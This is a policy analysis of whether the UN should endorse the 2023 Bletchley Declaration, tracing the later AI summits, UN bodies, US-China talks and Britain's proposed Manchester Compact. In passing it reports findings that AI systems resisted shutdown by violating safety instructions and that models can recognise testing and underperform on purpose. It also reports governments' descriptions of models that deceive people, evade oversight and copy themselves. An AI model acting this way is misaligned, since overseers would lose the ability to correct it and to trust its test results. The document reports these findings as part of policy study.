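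The Assembly set up both bodies through resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The resolution gives the Dialogue seven themes, including safe, secure and trustworthy systems, capacity gaps, human rights, open-source software, and the "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI. The United Nations' published list of themes does not mention frontier models or catastrophic harm.

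| Subject | What the Assembly has adopted | What the Declaration contains |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Nothing specific, since the texts deal with AI in general | A separate class of models with particular risks |
| Severity of harm | Accidents, misuse, discrimination and wider inequality | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Control | Human oversight of AI systems | Loss of control, partly because people do not fully understand what the models can do |
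| Developers | Companies should obey the law and respect human rights | A "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of frontier AI |
| Testing | Encouragement to test for risks before deployment | Testing as part of the developer's responsibility |
| Capacity-building | A resolution of its own and a section of the Compact | A general welcome |

The Declaration overlaps considerably with existing UN language. The March 2024 resolution is at least as useful on testing, and the UN is well ahead on capacity-building. A sponsor would be overstating the case by claiming that the Declaration would introduce AI safety to the UN, because "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI has been standard UN language since 2024.

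By endorsing the Declaration, the General Assembly would acknowledge that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe and that people could lose control of it. In the UN texts, human oversight usually means that a person can review or correct an automated decision. That is little help against loss of control, because the system might mislead the reviewer. Endorsement would also single out the few companies that build the most powerful systems, which the UN texts do not do.

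The Assembly has never endorsed the Declaration. At least one UN document, the Advisory Body's 2024 report, mentions it, but only as one of the initiatives that left many countries out, and the experts who wrote the report were acting in a personal capacity. The UN's public account of the Dialogue's origins refers only to the Compact and resolution 79/325. The Scientific Panel likewise justifies its place at the UN by citing the Compact and the Advisory Body. The UN's work on AI has therefore developed alongside the Bletchley process, with little formal connection to it.

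### What governments asked for in 2026

The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every member state could attend. Brookings describes all 193 as having taken part, but the UN counted delegations from 163 countries. The organisers had spent six months collecting views and received more than 1,500 written submissions. More than half came from Asia and Africa, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

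Only governments ranked capacity-building first in those submissions, while most other groups ranked safety first. This seems to hurt the chances of a text on frontier risk, because only governments vote in the General Assembly.

The ranking may show less disagreement than it seems to. The OECD's reply (2026) shows that the consultation form asked respondents to choose up to four of the seven themes. If governments filled in the same form, one that chose capacity-building could also have chosen safety. The UN's announcement, which IT-Online carried in full, gives the theme that governments ranked first but not where they ranked safety, which could have been a close second or a distant fifth. It is also unclear what respondents meant by safety, since the theme ranges from unreliable medical software to loss of control.

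The Geneva meeting was less encouraging, because frontier risk was not among the four areas where the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found views converging. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists these areas as AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists much the same themes.

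The omission of catastrophic risk suggests that few delegations came to Geneva to talk about it. It does not prove that governments reject the idea, because the co-chairs had little reason to list a subject on which delegations disagreed or which few of them raised. According to Brookings, the co-chairs also said that embedding human rights in AI governance would take practical implementation and not just new declarations. Delegates who agree may ask why the Assembly should spend time on a declaration that is three years old.

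A sponsor would therefore have to offer more on capacity-building than the Declaration's own passage on developing countries does. A resolution could pair that passage with public testing capacity and technical training, the two priorities that fit together most naturally. Most governments can't examine a frontier model themselves, so a promise to help them learn would serve both the countries that want capacity and those that want safety, though it would need funding.

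The Dialogue's next session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with ambassadors from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. South Korea is a party to the Declaration and hosted the summit that followed it, so at least one co-chair will know the text. The session coincides with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. Participants at a Brookings forum pointed out that it is also the last session the Assembly has authorised so far, whereas the Panel has a three-year term. The Dialogue can't adopt resolutions, but a sponsor could use it to find out who would support one.

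The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes a more ambitious agenda for these meetings, with six outcomes beginning with a global framework for evaluating frontier models. If governments agreed to that framework, they would go well beyond the Declaration, which mentions evaluation metrics only as something each country's policies should include.

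### The Panel's warning

The strongest argument that endorsement would add little is that the first report of the UN's own Scientific Panel, published a week before the Dialogue, already goes further than the Declaration on frontier risk. The panel has 40 members from all regions and is co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.

The Panel warns that the gap between what AI can do and people's ability to manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. To avoid being shut down, AI systems in laboratory tests have violated safety instructions. Some models can also recognise when people are testing them, so they could hide dangerous abilities by performing badly on purpose. The Panel can cite these experiments as evidence about loss of control, which the governments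 at Bletchley Park described in 2023 as a possibility that needed study.

According to the United Nations report, AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that the companies choose to share. The Panel writes that without independent assessment of the kind that exists for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Some companies have held back models that exceeded a risk threshold, but they set the threshold themselves and nobody outside checks it.

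At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). If every government already has this warning from a body the Assembly created, a resolution repeating the Bletchley Declaration's weaker warning from 2023 might seem unnecessary.

But governments can receive the Panel's warning without agreeing with it. The Panel's members, who include two from China, two from the United States and one from Russia, serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for any government. The report also carries a notice that it does not represent the views of the United Nations. The members broadly agree on the findings, but each is free to disagree with particular points. The Declaration is much less informative, but in it governments themselves acknowledge the danger, which the Panel cannot do for them.

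The Panel also makes no recommendations. Its mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and according to Brookings the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The report therefore has no equivalent of the 11 cyber norms for the Assembly to call on states to follow. The Declaration could fill a small part of that gap with its clause on developers' responsibility for making frontier AI safe.

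This suggests a fourth possibility, which borrows from the cyber precedent and may be more promising than endorsing the whole Declaration. The Assembly could welcome the Panel's report, as it welcomed the experts' report in 2015, and call on members to be guided by its findings on control and testing. The same resolution could restate the Declaration's passages on catastrophic harm and the responsibility of developers. Members would be responding to work they had commissioned themselves. Russia could support the resolution without joining a British list, and China would be reaffirming passages it had already accepted, in the forum it prefers.

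The United States has since turned against global rules on AI, so consensus would be uncertain even for this resolution. Other governments might resist being "guided" by a report that describes itself as preliminary. The sponsors would be using only a few sentences of the Declaration, and might gather votes more easily if they did not mention Bletchley Park.

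## How the later summits moved away from frontier risk

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments resolved to sustain a global dialogue on AI. They met again in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and each summit produced at least one new text. The ministers in Seoul repeated most of the Declaration's warnings about frontier AI and added detail, but the governments in Paris and New Delhi dropped the subject. A sponsor at the UN therefore cannot argue that every later summit confirmed the warnings.

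### Seoul went further than Bletchley

The AI Seoul Summit produced two government texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the shorter one, the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), on 21 May. These were the same governments that had supported the statement on safety testing at Bletchley Park, so China was missing again. The leaders recognised the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop frontier AI, but did not describe what could go wrong. They also promised to keep supporting the G7's Hiroshima Code and called for cooperation to promote democratic values, neither of which would have made it easier for China to join.

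A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China, Brazil and Ireland had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but are not among the 27, while Mexico and New Zealand are new.

The ministers used the word "frontier" 13 times and were more specific than the Declaration about the dangers. They said a model might help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving or manipulating people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The Declaration refers to this only as "issues of control".

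The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, levels of risk or capability that would be severe without precautions. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Governments could have used the thresholds to decide which models were too dangerous to release unchanged, which would have made up for the Declaration's vague definition of frontier AI.

The ministers were more cautious in one respect, writing of "severe" risks where the Declaration refers to "catastrophic" harm. On content alone, their statement would still be a better text to take to the UN than the Declaration. The main argument against using it is that China didn't agree to it.

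In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, also made at Seoul, AI companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Many had done so by the Paris summit, but none presented its plan at the official event, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

### Paris changed the subject

France invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. Their statement lists 58 countries (counting the Vatican), the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. China, India and 21 other parties to the Bletchley Declaration signed. The United States and Britain did not, and Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are also not listed.

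The AI Action Summit statement set out six priorities: access to AI, openness and ethics, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. It gave safety one short paragraph, which called the Bletchley and Seoul summits "essential" to cooperation on the subject and noted the companies' commitments. The only risk it promised to keep addressing in that paragraph was to "information integrity". The statement did not mention frontier models, catastrophic harm, loss of control or the thresholds that the ministers in Seoul had planned to work on.

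In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended the summit, writes that organisations had to present their work on security threats and company safety plans in hotels around the city, and that the first International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. The opening speaker told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Ó hÉigeartaigh works on extreme risks from AI and was plainly disappointed, but CSIS gives a similar account. It reports lively discussion of safety at the side events, some of which dealt with loss of human control, while leaders on the main stage talked about investment.

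### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The reasons for the American refusal are known mostly from press reports. According to CSIS, the United States disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. RUSI's commentary cites a report in The Times that Washington had insisted that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If this is right, Washington got only the first of these demands. The final text has passages on energy and sustainability, and its signatories reaffirm their commitment to the UN's planned dialogue and scientific panel.

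Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but to talk about AI opportunity, according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

Britain gave almost the opposite reason for not signing. A government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Five months later, Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, adding that Britain had agreed with much of the text. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

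Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it would leave room to work closely with American partners.

If Britain's explanation is sincere, it refused to sign partly because the statement had too little on frontier risk, the focus of Bletchley. The United States refused for other reasons, and would probably have objected even more to a statement with more on frontier risk.

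### New Delhi brought everyone back

The fourth summit was the first in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) notes in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. The declaration text published by the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and IFAD, a UN fund for rural development. Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a total of 91: 89 countries and the two organisations.

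The United States, Britain and China all endorsed it, as did Iran, Israel, Ukraine and Russia, which has never joined the Bletchley Declaration. Of the 29 Bletchley countries, only Nigeria and Türkiye have not endorsed it.

The New Delhi Declaration covers seven subjects, including access to computing resources, skills, science and energy efficiency. It does not contain the words "frontier", "risk" or "safety", or mention Bletchley. In the passage closest to these topics, the participants recognise "the importance of security in AI systems" and of voluntary measures led by industry, and the declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times in all.

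The participants mostly use the neutral phrase "take note of" for other documents, such as a charter on spreading AI and a handbook on training workers. Companies separately made "Frontier AI Impact Commitments", but the first concerns data on how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi text is hard to reconcile with its reasons for refusing to sign in Paris, because the new text contains even less on global governance and national security. The American position is easier to follow, because the text does not mention the UN, diversity or inclusivity, and deals with the environment only through energy and natural resources.

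### The texts side by side

The EU is a party to all five texts.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul leaders, 2024 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 28, now 29 | 10 | 27 | 58 | 89 |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reference to Bletchley | Not applicable | Builds on the summit's work | Acknowledges the summit's achievements | Commends the summit's role | None |
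| Frontier models | Main subject | Particular responsibility of developers | Outside evaluations and a plan for thresholds | None | None |
| Gravest harm | "Serious, even catastrophic" | Unspecified | "Severe", including help with chemical or biological weapons | Harm to "information integrity" | None |
| Loss of control | "Issues of control" | None | Models that evade human oversight | None | None |

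The summits moved away from frontier risk in the nine months between Seoul and Paris. The shift was nearly complete, since no summit text after Seoul refers to frontier models.

None of the later texts mentions the Bletchley Declaration. Their references to Bletchley are to the summit, except in an annex where the leaders in Seoul acknowledged the testing statement from Bletchley Park by title. The ministers came closer to citing the Declaration when they reaffirmed "the particular responsibility of developers", but they did not name their source.

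### Why the subject changed

The obvious explanation is that the governments changed. Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, and Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit. In his RUSI commentary, Ó hÉigeartaigh admits that he and many others underestimated how quickly political priorities were shifting.

This explains Vance's speech but not the new theme. Both Seoul texts, from May 2024, already call the next meeting the "AI Action Summit", so France had chosen the name before either election. The agenda had also begun to widen in Seoul, where the leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" and did not rank safety above the other two.

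The hosts' interests fit the timing better, since a host seeking investment has little reason to open with a warning about catastrophe. Macron used the Paris summit to present France as Europe's leader in AI and announced €109 billion of investment, while the European Commission announced a €200 billion fund. India wanted to serve as a counterweight to the United States and China, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), and Nolan credits India's summit with a "$200 billion boost" in a headline.

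Commercial competition pushed the summits further from frontier risk. CSIS saw the Paris summit as a sign that AI had become a source of rivalry between states instead of a reason to cooperate. Companies that had promised safety plans used the summit to launch products, and US Vice President JD Vance offered other countries a partnership on American terms.

More developing countries attended the later summits, and they had their own demands. A government whose citizens hardly use AI will naturally ask about access before loss of control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but that the share is probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In a speech published by the United Nations, Guterres warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots".

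But meeting those demands did not require leaving out frontier risk. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all agreed to the ministers' statement in Seoul, which covers biological weapons and self-copying models as well as digital divides and sustainable development. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 International AI Safety Report the same month he hosted the New Delhi summit. He praised its coverage of "dangerous capability thresholds" and wrote that fair access to computing power and data was essential too. Neither he nor his government seems to have seen safety and access as alternatives, yet the declaration included only access.

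The hosts' choices therefore seem to have mattered most in Paris. In New Delhi, the desire for the United States to sign may have mattered as much, but there is no direct evidence of how India negotiated the text.

### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, seven weeks after the UN's dialogue meets in New York. Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, announced the dates in July 2026. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), he wanted to emphasise participation by all countries, including developing ones, and better links between rule-making, science and practical uses. Speaking for about 40 countries that work together on freedom online, he also warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions.

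Frontier risk was not among these priorities. The Swiss could still add it, since Switzerland is a party to the Declaration and the agenda is not final. In August the government put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its plans, with a budget of nearly 6 million francs, as ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports.

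After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits. They wanted to concentrate on existing commitments such as the Global Digital Compact and the UN's scientific panel. Ending the summits would have suited those who want to move the Bletchley agenda to the UN, but the summits have continued.

### Has the Declaration lost its authority?

A non-binding text gains authority mostly because governments keep repeating it. States have reaffirmed the 2015 cyber norms, and the General Assembly still votes regularly on the Hague Code. The Bletchley Declaration has not been reaffirmed in this way. Its parties wrote four later texts without naming it, and the last two, from Paris and New Delhi, left out its main subject, frontier risk. A UN delegate could fairly ask why the same governments now want the whole UN to endorse a statement about that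 risk.

No party has withdrawn from the Declaration, and nothing in the Paris or New Delhi texts contradicts it. A government can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and still sign a document about skills and energy. If the host largely decides what a summit is about, these texts are also weak evidence of what the other governments think, because the same countries might have signed something quite different under another host.

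The Declaration's supporters can also argue that the work on frontier risk moved elsewhere. In his RUSI commentary after Paris, Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against steering the Indian summit back to Bletchley's goals. He expected that combining extreme risks with inclusion and economic growth would produce weak results on all three. He wanted separate technical channels limited to the most advanced models, and thought the United States would accept these more easily because they didn't imply broad regulation.

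Two such channels already existed: the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, and the network of AI safety institutes.

### The International AI Safety Report

The second and latest edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chaired it again, and more than 100 experts contributed. The UN, the OECD, the EU and 29 countries each nominated someone to its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

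These 29 countries are Mexico and every party to the Bletchley Declaration except the United States. China is among them. In November 2025 the panel still had representatives from 30 countries, according to *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025). Bengio has confirmed that the United States, which supported the first edition, declined to back the new one. American officials had commented on earlier drafts, and it is unclear whether they disliked the content or were avoiding another international project.

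The report has stayed much closer to the Declaration than the summits have. Bengio and colleagues quote the Declaration to explain their focus on risks "at the 'frontier' of AI", among which they list misuse, issues of control and cybersecurity. In the second edition, they dropped the first edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly to avoid overlap with the UN's scientific panel, but kept a full section on loss of control.

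Like the UN's panel, the International AI Safety Report 2026 warned that models can recognise when they are being tested, which has made safety testing before release harder. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety plans in 2025, which suggests that companies still held to the promises made in Seoul after the summits had moved on to other topics.

Governments have not agreed to the report's findings. The panel gives technical feedback and endorses no policy, and a disclaimer says the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. China's nomination of an expert shows that it still considers the subject worth studying, but does not commit it to anything. The report therefore can't replace the Declaration as evidence of what states have accepted.

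The report also relies heavily on Britain, whose AI Security Institute provides the secretariat together with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. If the British government stopped supporting it, the report would need a new host.

### The network of AI safety institutes

The network began with the annex to the Seoul leaders' declaration, in which ten governments and the EU stated their "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They wanted to share information about models, develop tests together and make their methods compatible. China was not one of the ten. When the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, its members were nine countries and the EU, again without China.

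China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, brings together testing centres in Beijing and Shanghai and, according to CSIS, works somewhat differently from them. Chinese experts came to Paris and called for cooperation on AI risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped that a country on good terms with both sides, such as Singapore, could help connect them. But he wanted Britain and the United States to develop their joint testing work first and then bring in "other allied nations", which would not include China, perhaps through the network.

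His prediction about the United States has not held up well so far. The country chaired the network in early 2025 but then missed two of the joint testing exercises, and a year later it declined to back the Safety Report. Meanwhile, it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which is very broad. The United States seems to mind a wide agenda less than he thought, at least when it doesn't have to commit to anything.

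Work on frontier risk has therefore continued through the technical channels, but the two most important participants, China and the United States, are not together in either one. China is part of the Safety Report but was left out of the network, while the United States helped found the network but has left the report. Of the five summit texts, only the Bletchley Declaration has both governments acknowledging a danger from frontier AI. This is a good argument for the Declaration, although it depends on a statement from 2023.

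### The New Delhi text as a rival

Anyone who wants a text that all UN members could accept might reasonably prefer the New Delhi Declaration. It has the support of 89 countries, three times as many as the Bletchley Declaration, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. If every UN member voted, those 89 would be only eight short of a majority. Twelve African countries support it, compared with three for Bletchley, although that still leaves out most of the continent. It also deals with the subjects that governments ranked first in the UN's 2026 consultation.

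The New Delhi summit also weakens the main argument for the Declaration. Supporters of Bletchley have been able to claim that it brought the United States and China together on AI when the G7 could not, but New Delhi brought both countries together too, along with Russia.

Endorsing the New Delhi text would achieve very little. The General Assembly already has a resolution on building AI capacity, negotiated by all its members, and the New Delhi text would add mainly a list of voluntary projects. Because it would add nothing on frontier risk, a sponsor concerned about catastrophic harm who switched to it would gain votes but give up their reason for going to the UN.

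The New Delhi Declaration could still compete with the Bletchley Declaration for support, as the UN missile study did with the Hague Code. A government that wanted to avoid a vote on catastrophic harm could instead propose welcoming the New Delhi Declaration, which is newer and has far more support. Bletchley's sponsors would then have to explain why the New Delhi Declaration was not enough, and 62 of the 164 governments they were trying to persuade would already have endorsed it.

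## Whether the main parties still back it, and the newer texts

The United States, China and Britain all endorsed the New Delhi text in February 2026, so they can still agree on a document about AI, at least when it leaves out risk. Nobody has asked them how they would vote on the Bletchley Declaration, so that has to be inferred. The best evidence is what they have said and agreed since 2025.

### What Washington has told the UN

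In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally or govern it globally. Five months later the United States voted against appointing the 40 members of the General Assembly's Scientific Panel. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay casting the other vote against.

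That vote is probably the best guide to how the United States would treat the Declaration. The Panel can't even make recommendations, and the United States had earlier let the Assembly create it, so the administration seems to have objected mainly to the UN taking up the subject at all. A resolution endorsing the Declaration would be just as harmless, but the same objection would apply.

But the Trump administration does sign some international texts on AI. The United States endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration even though Kratsios repeated his rejection of global governance there. It also used its 2026 G20 presidency to promote a text of its own. At a meeting of ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in early September, American officials pressed the other members not to create new rules for AI or new bodies to oversee it, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to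 AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). Kratsios asked them to adopt the Carolina Principles, under which governments "reserve new regulation for novel considerations".

The G20 countries adopted the principles on emerging technologies. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that "all 20 countries" had agreed, including China. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports that China accepted only part of a statement by G20 finance ministers that same week, so it was evidently reading the drafts closely.

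The wording of *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) is compatible with the Declaration. The G20 ministers prefer existing rules for each sector to new requirements, MeriTalk reports, and the Declaration recommends a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. A sponsor could argue that loss of control is one of the "novel considerations" that justify new rules. But the emphasis is very different, because the Carolina Principles open with prosperity, growth and jobs, while the Declaration soon turns to the risk of catastrophe.

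### Trump in Shenzhen

President Trump said at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026 that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which quotes him from press pool reports, notes that he did not name any rule he wanted to remove.

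Read literally, nothing in Trump's speech would prevent him from supporting the Declaration, because it contains no robust regulation. His opinion of the danger is a bigger problem. He has called warnings that AI threatens human existence a "HOAX" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The Declaration doesn't use the word "existential", but "catastrophic harm" from "issues of control" is close enough that his officials would notice.

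The administration is telling other governments to hold off on overseeing frontier models, but it takes frontier AI more seriously at home. Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* that the White House had finalised, but not published, a framework for reviewing some frontier models before deployment. Officials were also debating a regulatory body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump on AI, opposed any such body.

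The Declaration's support for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals is also an obstacle. Its parties want AI to help achieve those goals, and they mention climate, biodiversity and inclusion. In March 2025 an American diplomat told the General Assembly that the United States rejected the goals, and it has since voted against resolutions that mention them. A US administration might therefore vote against the current text even if it agreed with everything in it about frontier AI.

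A sponsor could avoid this by restating only the passages on frontier risk, but would then lose the advantage of offering a finished text. The United States looks very unlikely to vote for the Declaration unchanged, and an abstention would be a good result.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December, and discussed AI each time. Their governments described the results differently:

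| Meeting | What the American side reported | What the Chinese side reported |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talk of "possibly working together for guardrails", and a planned dialogue | An agreement to hold a dialogue between the two governments on AI |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue, a channel for AI incidents, and an agreed name for the technology | The incident channel; Xi's call for AI to stay under human control |
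| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions | Xi's call to coordinate on security risks and human control, with no specific mechanism |

After the Beijing meeting, reporters asked Trump what kind of guardrails he meant. He replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, 2026). Four days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was a little more definite. He said the two presidents had agreed to open a dialogue on AI, and called on the "two leading AI powers" to improve AI governance together (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). This matched what Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had already said.

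The September meeting produced the firmest results. Both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

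According to the White House, both leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Xi still said "artificial intelligence" in the remarks IANS quotes from Shenzhen two months later. The disagreement is trivial, but it shows that one government's fact sheet can be very different from a text both governments have agreed to.

Kratsios wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. He was commenting on talks between two governments, so he would presumably take a firmer line on a text meant for all 193 UN member states.

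In November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it "good to have at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent described a more specific understanding, that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. In the same sentence he narrowed this to "major military actions", which would leave out smaller ones.

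The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting is vaguer. In it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and Trump calls for cooperation on super intelligence, but no specific safety mechanism is described. Bessent is therefore the main source for the military understanding. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

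It has a precedent in the agreement Biden and Xi reached in Lima in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was still the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI when the Asia Society published *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* ahead of the new talks. The two governments had also held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the US presidency changed hands. The channel agreed in September could also end with a change of president.

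These agreements both help and hurt the Declaration's supporters. By seeking a hotline for AI incidents, the Trump administration has accepted that such incidents could be dangerous enough to need one, despite Trump's talk of hoaxes. But the two countries that matter most can now discuss the danger privately, so they have less need of a UN text.

### Xi on human control

Xi's position has been steadier than Trump's, and he has raised human control of AI at least three times in five months. In July he called for measures against loss of control. At the White House on 24 September he said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Xi raised human control again in Shenzhen in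 November.

Xi's message varies with his audience, however. Speaking to all the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he called AI an engine of growth, asked for freer flows of data across borders and promised $20 million for regional cooperation. He made his appeal about security risks in his meeting with Trump. One explanation is that Beijing sees loss of control mainly as a problem for the two countries that build the most advanced models. Another is that he was telling a mixed group of economies what they wanted to hear, much as governments at the UN put capacity-building first.

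Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, supports the first approach. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), she argues that the two governments should cooperate in practical ways while they compete, and finds it remarkable that they went more than two years without an official dialogue on AI.

Nothing Xi said in 2026 makes China less likely to vote for the Declaration. American opposition might even make China more likely to do so, because it could support a UN text on AI safety without giving anything up and leave the United States to explain its refusal. That would be awkward for the sponsors, because the vote would show that the two powers no longer agree on a text presented as their common ground.

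Chips are the most likely source of trouble with China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. The rule applies to operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil are parties to the Declaration. If the sponsors let members amend the text, China would no longer be alone in asking for a clause against trade restrictions.

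### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain would almost certainly vote for a text it wrote. But its current prime minister is working on a new one.

Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, told reporters in September that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a worldwide agreement on AI. According to Stanciuc, he thought Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China and the expertise of its AI Security Institute. At that point he was careful to say he was no "doom-monger".

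By 30 November Burnham sounded more worried. He told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which systems could build their successors without human control. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports him saying that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months". He had just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and received a briefing from the AI Security Institute, and he asked the institute to publish the briefing.

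Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public hear about them.
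- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham addressed his call to governments, but developers would have to do most of the work, reporting the incidents and submitting to the checks. In this the Compact resembles the Hiroshima Code more than the Declaration, although Burnham wants states to agree to it. It is unclear from the announcement whether the Compact would be binding, but it probably wouldn't be, because the G20 normally issues political declarations.

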